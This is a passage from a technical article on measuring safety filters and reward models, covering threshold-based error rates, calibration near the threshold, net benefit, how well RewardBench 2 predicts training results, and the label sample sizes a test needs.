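The simplest measure at the threshold is the false-accept rate at a fixed false-reject rate. For a filter that blocks scores of at least $\tau$, the tester sets $\tau$ from a false-reject budget $\alpha$, then calculates

$$\text{FA}(\tau) = \frac{\text{harmful outputs scoring below } \tau}{\text{all harmful outputs}}.$$

This measure doesn't account for calibration or the severity of each error, and it describes only one operating point. That point may not exist if many scores are tied. If 3% of acceptable prompts have the maximum score of 1, a threshold can block either no acceptable prompts or at least 3% of them, but not 1%. *Readout and Operating-Point Sensitivity in Event-Stream Candidate Selection* (2026) warns that drawing straight lines between points on an ROC curve can produce rates that no threshold achieves.

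Such interpolation can cause large errors. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) recalculated 21 published results for filters on AI agents. The public code behind those results had interpolated between thresholds. Directly counting the decisions changed the false-positive rate in 19 of them. One published rate was 50%, but the filter had wrongly flagged only 23 of 1,500 cases, or 1.5%.

Partial area under the ROC curve covers a range of false-reject rates. If $c(u)$ is the share of harmful outputs caught at a false-reject rate of $u$, then

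$$\text{partial area} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} c(u)\,du,$$

which is the average catch rate between 0 and $\alpha$. Random guessing gives $\alpha/2$, so 0.1 is the chance level for a range up to 20%.

Two filters with the same average can differ greatly at the false-reject rate the developer will use. Suppose one filter catches 60% of harm at every false-reject rate up to 1%, while another's catch rate rises steadily from 30% to 90% over that range. Both have a partial area of 0.6, but the second catches only 36% of harm at a false-reject rate of 0.1% and 90% at 1%. Partial area, like the full ROC curve, also doesn't measure calibration.

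### Calibration in a band

Testers usually measure calibration by sorting scores into bins and averaging the gap between stated and observed frequencies, weighting each bin by its number of cases. By this measure, Na's filter without reasoning had an error of 4.3%, and rescaling its scores reduced this to 1.5%.

In real traffic, easy cases dominate such an average. Suppose 99% of prompts score 0.001 and are harmful that often, while the other 1% score 0.05 but are harmful 20% of the time. The average error is only 0.15 percentage points, although the filter understates the risk fourfold at a threshold of 0.05. A tester can find this by using only the $n_B$ outputs with estimates $\hat p_i$ within a distance $h$ of the threshold:

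$$\text{band error} = \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{|\hat p_i-\tau|\le h}(y_i-\hat p_i),$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for others.

Like other calibration tests, this measure can't detect a filter that gives risky and safe outputs the same score, and it leaves out confident misses. Measuring a 5% frequency to within one percentage point also takes about 1,825 labels. The group of 71 failures at Mozilla, 51 of them regressions, was far too small for that precision.

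### Net benefit and regret

Net benefit, a measure from medical statistics, combines both kinds of error using their relative harm. For $n$ outputs it is

$$\text{NB}(\tau) = \frac{\text{right blocks}}{n} - \frac{\text{wrong blocks}}{n}\cdot\frac{\tau}{1-\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the probability of harm at which blocking becomes worthwhile. In the earlier example with 100,000 harmless prompts and 1,000 harmful ones, blocking scores above 0.7 stops 800 harmful prompts and 1,500 harmless ones. If a false accept is 19 times as bad as a false reject, $\tau$ is 0.05 and each wrong block cancels a nineteenth of a right one. The filter is then as useful as one that catches 721 harmful prompts without any false rejects. Blocking scores above 0.8 gives 674, and blocking scores above 0.6 gives 669. Blocking everything gives −4,263, which is far worse than having no filter.

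A decision curve plots a filter's net benefit against $\tau$, alongside the net benefit of blocking everything and of blocking nothing. It shows the values of $\tau$ at which a filter is worth using and at which one filter becomes better than another. Each point assumes that the scores are calibrated and that the test data contain the same share of harm as real traffic.

The average cost of decisions contains the same information. If $\pi$ is the share of outputs that are harmful, $\text{FR}$ the false-reject rate, and the two costs are scaled to add up to 1, then

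$$\text{cost}(\tau) = \tau(1-\pi)\,\text{FR} + (1-\tau)\,\pi\,\text{FA}.$$

In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues call this quantity regret because they compare each decision with perfect foresight. Regret can also be defined relative to the best decision given the true probability. That regret is smaller, and a tester can't calculate it from labels alone. But the two definitions differ by the same amount for every model tested on the same outputs, so the difference between two models' average costs estimates the difference in their expected regret. Net benefit equals $\pi - \text{cost}(\tau)/(1-\tau)$, so at any one threshold it ranks models in the same order as average cost does. Both measures need a cost ratio, and both treat all false accepts as equally bad.

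### When the threshold is uncertain

A developer may know only that customers will choose thresholds between $a$ and $b$. Flores and colleagues adapt the Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome, to this case. If every threshold in the range is equally likely, the average cost is

$$\frac{1}{2(b-a)}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big(y-\text{clip}(\hat p)\big)^2-\mathbb{E}\big(y-\text{clip}(y)\big)^2\Big],$$

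where "clip" moves any value outside the range to its nearest end. (Flores and colleagues omit the 2, which doesn't affect the ranking of models.) With a range from 0.02 to 0.10, a harmful prompt with an estimate of 0.04 gets past every threshold above 0.04 and adds 0.70. With an estimate above 0.10 it adds nothing, and with any estimate below 0.02 it adds the maximum, 0.94. This lack of distinction outside the range is a problem in training but not in testing.

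Restricting the range of thresholds used for scoring can reverse the ranking of two models. Flores and colleagues compared models that predict breast cancer, for which medical guidelines recommend preventive treatment above a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. One model, trained with an internal threshold of 2%, had a Brier score of 0.0415 over all thresholds, compared with 0.0263 for its ordinary version (lower is better). Between 1.66% and 3%, its score was about 18% lower than the ordinary version's. They did not test an ordinary model recalibrated for that range, so the result shows that the choice of measure matters but not that the special training was necessary.

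Few researchers use such measures. Flores and colleagues used a language model to classify the measures in 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. At ICML (machine learning) and FAccT (fairness), more than half of the papers evaluating yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy, which equals net benefit only when both kinds of error are equally bad. At CHIL, a health conference, the area under the ROC curve was the most common measure. Fewer than 15% of papers used a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score.

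The table shows which measure suits what a developer knows. It follows the scheme of Flores and colleagues, except for the row on false-reject limits, which the scheme doesn't cover.

| What the developer knows | Suitable measure | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| How bad each error is | Net benefit or average cost at one threshold | Performance if the threshold moves |
| A range for how bad each error is | Brier score restricted to that range | Performance outside the range |
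| A limit on false rejects | False-accept rate at that limit | How bad each error is |
| How many cases reviewers can read | Share of those cases that are harmful | Calibration |
| That review capacity will vary | Area under the ROC curve | Calibration and costs |

### What a reward-model benchmark averages

RewardBench 2, from Malik and colleagues, tests reward models on 1,865 prompts in six areas. In five of them, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, and the model must give the right one the highest score, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The sixth area, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The model must score every right answer above the wrong ones by a clear margin.

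The final score is the unweighted average of the six area scores. Ties has 102 prompts and the largest area has 495, so each Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as a prompt in the largest area. The best model in Malik and colleagues' results scored 84.1 and the runner-up scored 82.1. A rough calculation gives the top score a 95% margin of error of about 2 points, with more than two-thirds of the variance coming from the two smallest areas, which have 262 prompts between them.

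The benchmark has no accept threshold. Suppose a reward model gives the right response to one prompt a score of 5 and the wrong ones 4, 3 and 2. On another prompt, it gives the right response −1 and the wrong ones −2, −3 and −4. The model ranks the right response first on both prompts, but any single threshold that accepts both right responses also accepts at least three of the six wrong ones.

A tester could get a threshold-based score from the same data by pooling all the responses, finding the threshold that accepts 90% of the correct ones, and counting the incorrect ones that also pass. This score would reflect the offsets between prompts that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found to matter when selecting across prompts. But it would also depend on the benchmark's artificial mix of errors, so testers could use it to compare reward models but not to predict a false-accept rate in use.

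*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that reward models with better calibration on RewardBench 2 tended to score higher on that benchmark, with exceptions. The paper measured the stated probability that a response is the best of four, which doesn't show whether that response is good enough to accept.

In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) use a verifier that examines all the candidate answers to a maths problem together and predicts the probability that each is correct, which allows a threshold. It was better calibrated than the other verifiers they compared and improved best-of-64 accuracy by up to 6%. When the program stopped as soon as a score passed a threshold, it matched the accuracy of the other verifiers in less than half the time. The new design changed both ranking and calibration, so better calibration may not explain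 all of these gains.

### How well benchmarks predict results

RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models perform at best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each question, and the models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with their average results. They used a fairly weak language model to write the responses, because stronger ones gave too many right answers to reveal differences between reward models. The correlation may be lower when a strong language model writes the responses.

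The prediction is much worse for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used PPO, a standard training method, to train a language model with each of 17 reward models. The published scores give a correlation of 0.72 across all 17, but only 0.21 without one very poor reward model. Three of the reward models, including that one, were trained on deliberately reversed preferences, and without those three the correlation is −0.72.

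The negative correlation arises because the reward models with the highest benchmark scores were built from a different language model than the one being trained, and they gave poor results. The benchmark was useful for identifying bad reward models but not for choosing among decent ones. The nine good reward models that matched the training setup had benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7, but the results of the models trained with them all lay between 59.5 and 60.7.

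*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two reward models that scored 88.5 and 87.9 on RewardBench 2. The language model trained with the lower-scoring reward model kept improving, while the one trained with the higher-scoring reward model collapsed. Both reward models explain their verdicts in words, and the higher-scoring one gave unsound reasons for 36.7% of its correct verdicts, compared with 20.1% for the other.

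*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores have rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results. Two other benchmarks had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. All these values are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, which would be too few to distinguish the correlations from zero.

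The measure in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* comes closest to a threshold-based score for reinforcement learning. It counts a prompt as correct if the highest-scoring bad response scores below either the preferred response or the language model's current average reward. The average acts as a threshold because training rarely makes responses below it more likely. In tests with 13 reward models, this measure usually predicted the improvement from training better than ordinary ranking accuracy did.

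| Benchmark measure | Result it should predict | Reward models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 score, Malik and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 |
| The same | PPO training | 17 | 0.72 |
| The same, without the three reversed models | PPO training | 14 | −0.72 |
| RewardBench 2 accuracy, Lai and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | about 7 | 0.38 |
| The same, counting only verdicts with sound reasons | Reinforcement learning | about 7 | 0.92 |
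| Accuracy above the average reward, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* | Reinforcement learning | 13 | below 0.4 |

With seven reward models, a correlation of 0.38 has a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.9, and a correlation of 0.92 has one from about 0.6 to 0.99. Checking the reasons therefore looks useful despite the small sample, although one language model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the reference reasons and judged the match. *Nemotron-Cascade* also found that a reward model with a higher benchmark score didn't always produce a better language model, and that the reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more. The smallest reward model in that paper, for example, mainly taught the language model to write longer answers.

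For best-of-N, *Whether or Where?* suggests taking the average true reward of the top-scoring responses and subtracting the average for all responses. A negative result means that the top-scoring responses are worse, on average, than randomly chosen ones. The tester should use half of the questions to choose a limit on $N$ and the other half to check that the limit helps. A test with 16 responses per question provides little information about best-of-256.

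### How many examples a test needs

To estimate a rate $p$ to within a margin $m$ with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

$$n = \frac{3.84\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

examples. Estimating a false-reject rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 19,100 acceptable examples, of which the filter would wrongly block about 96. A rate of 0.05% to within 0.02 points takes 48,000. Estimating a false-accept rate of 5% to within one point takes 1,825 harmful examples, and if only one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample would need 18 million prompts to include that many.

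Testers don't need to label every example to find false rejects, which occur only among blocked prompts. When harm is rare, they can run 19,100 ordinary prompts through the filter and label only the hundred or so that it blocks. False accepts are harder to find because they occur among the prompts that pass, which are far more numerous.

Oversampling near the threshold helps with these. Suppose a filter accepts 100,000 prompts. The 5,000 that score just below the threshold include 500 harmful prompts, and the other 95,000 include 95, for a total of 595. The tester can label the two groups at different rates and correct for those rates as before to get an unbiased estimate of this total. The table shows the typical error of that estimate with 5,500 labels.

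| Sampling plan | Labels near the threshold | Labels elsewhere | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 275 | 5,225 | 101 |
| Most efficient split | 1,830 | 3,670 | 56 |
| Nearly all near the threshold | 5,000 | 500 | 134 |

The most efficient split puts two-thirds of the labels far from the threshold, and a purely random sample would need about 15,800 labels to match it. Concentrating nearly all the labels near the threshold is worse than sampling at random, because each harmful prompt found elsewhere then represents 190 others. About 61% of the time, the 500 labels far from the threshold would include no harmful prompts, and the tester would report 500 misses with unjustified confidence.

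*Active Testing* (2021) chooses test examples adaptively and warns that the resulting bias does far more harm in testing than in training, so reweighting is essential. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of labels further by using another model's predictions for every example and labels to correct them. The estimate stays unbiased even when the predictions are poor. On numerical tables and images, the method gave narrower confidence intervals than earlier methods, with the same reliability.

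A better sampling plan doesn't narrow the reported interval if the tester uses a formula meant for random samples. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) shows this for best-of-N accuracy on a fixed list of questions. At $N=64$, about three-quarters of the variance came from differences between questions. A tester can remove that part of the variance by sampling every question equally often. Doing so saved nothing with a standard interval for random samples, but it did produce savings with a formula that accounts for the smaller variance.

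### A test plan

1. Set the threshold on separate data. *CrisisFake* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-written posts about disasters, chooses its thresholds on one dataset, freezes them and applies them unchanged to another. Choosing the threshold on the test data would make any filter look better at meeting its budget than it is. *Readout and Operating-Point Sensitivity* also resamples the data used to set the threshold 1,000 times, to see how much the error rates depend on which examples it happened to contain.

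2. Compare decisions instead of scores. Run the old and new models on the same outputs, each at its own frozen threshold, and label the outputs on which they disagree, without telling the labellers which model blocked what. Outputs that both accept or both reject can't affect the difference in cost. Suppose the old filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless prompts and the new one 0.4%, and they disagree on 0.3%. Detecting the improvement with 80% probability takes about 23,500 shared prompts, with only 70 disagreements to label. Using different prompts for each filter would take about 70,000 per filter.

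3. Give an interval for the difference in cost as well as for each error rate. If many prompts come from the same people, resample people instead of prompts, because one person's prompts tend to resemble each other.

4. Repeat the comparison at neighbouring thresholds, for example at half and double the false-reject budget. A new model that wins at only one of them may have won by chance. A developer who picks the best of several thresholds after seeing the results needs intervals that hold for all of them at once. *ShiftGuard* (2026) fixes its list of candidate thresholds before looking at any calibration labels and calculates error limits that cover the whole list. With five thresholds, a simple correction is to use 99% intervals instead of 95% ones, which takes about 1.7 times as many examples. Choosing $N$ for best-of-N raises the same problem. For 100 questions and every $N$ up to 64,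 Sarkar and Baichoo calculate that a standard design needs 192,000 generated answers to measure the whole curve to within about 3 points. Their more efficient method needed 79,133.

5. Label a random sample of outputs far from the threshold, including some that both models accept. Comparing disagreements can't reveal mistakes the models share. If 3,000 randomly chosen accepted prompts contain no harmful ones, the true share could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 missed prompts in every million accepted.
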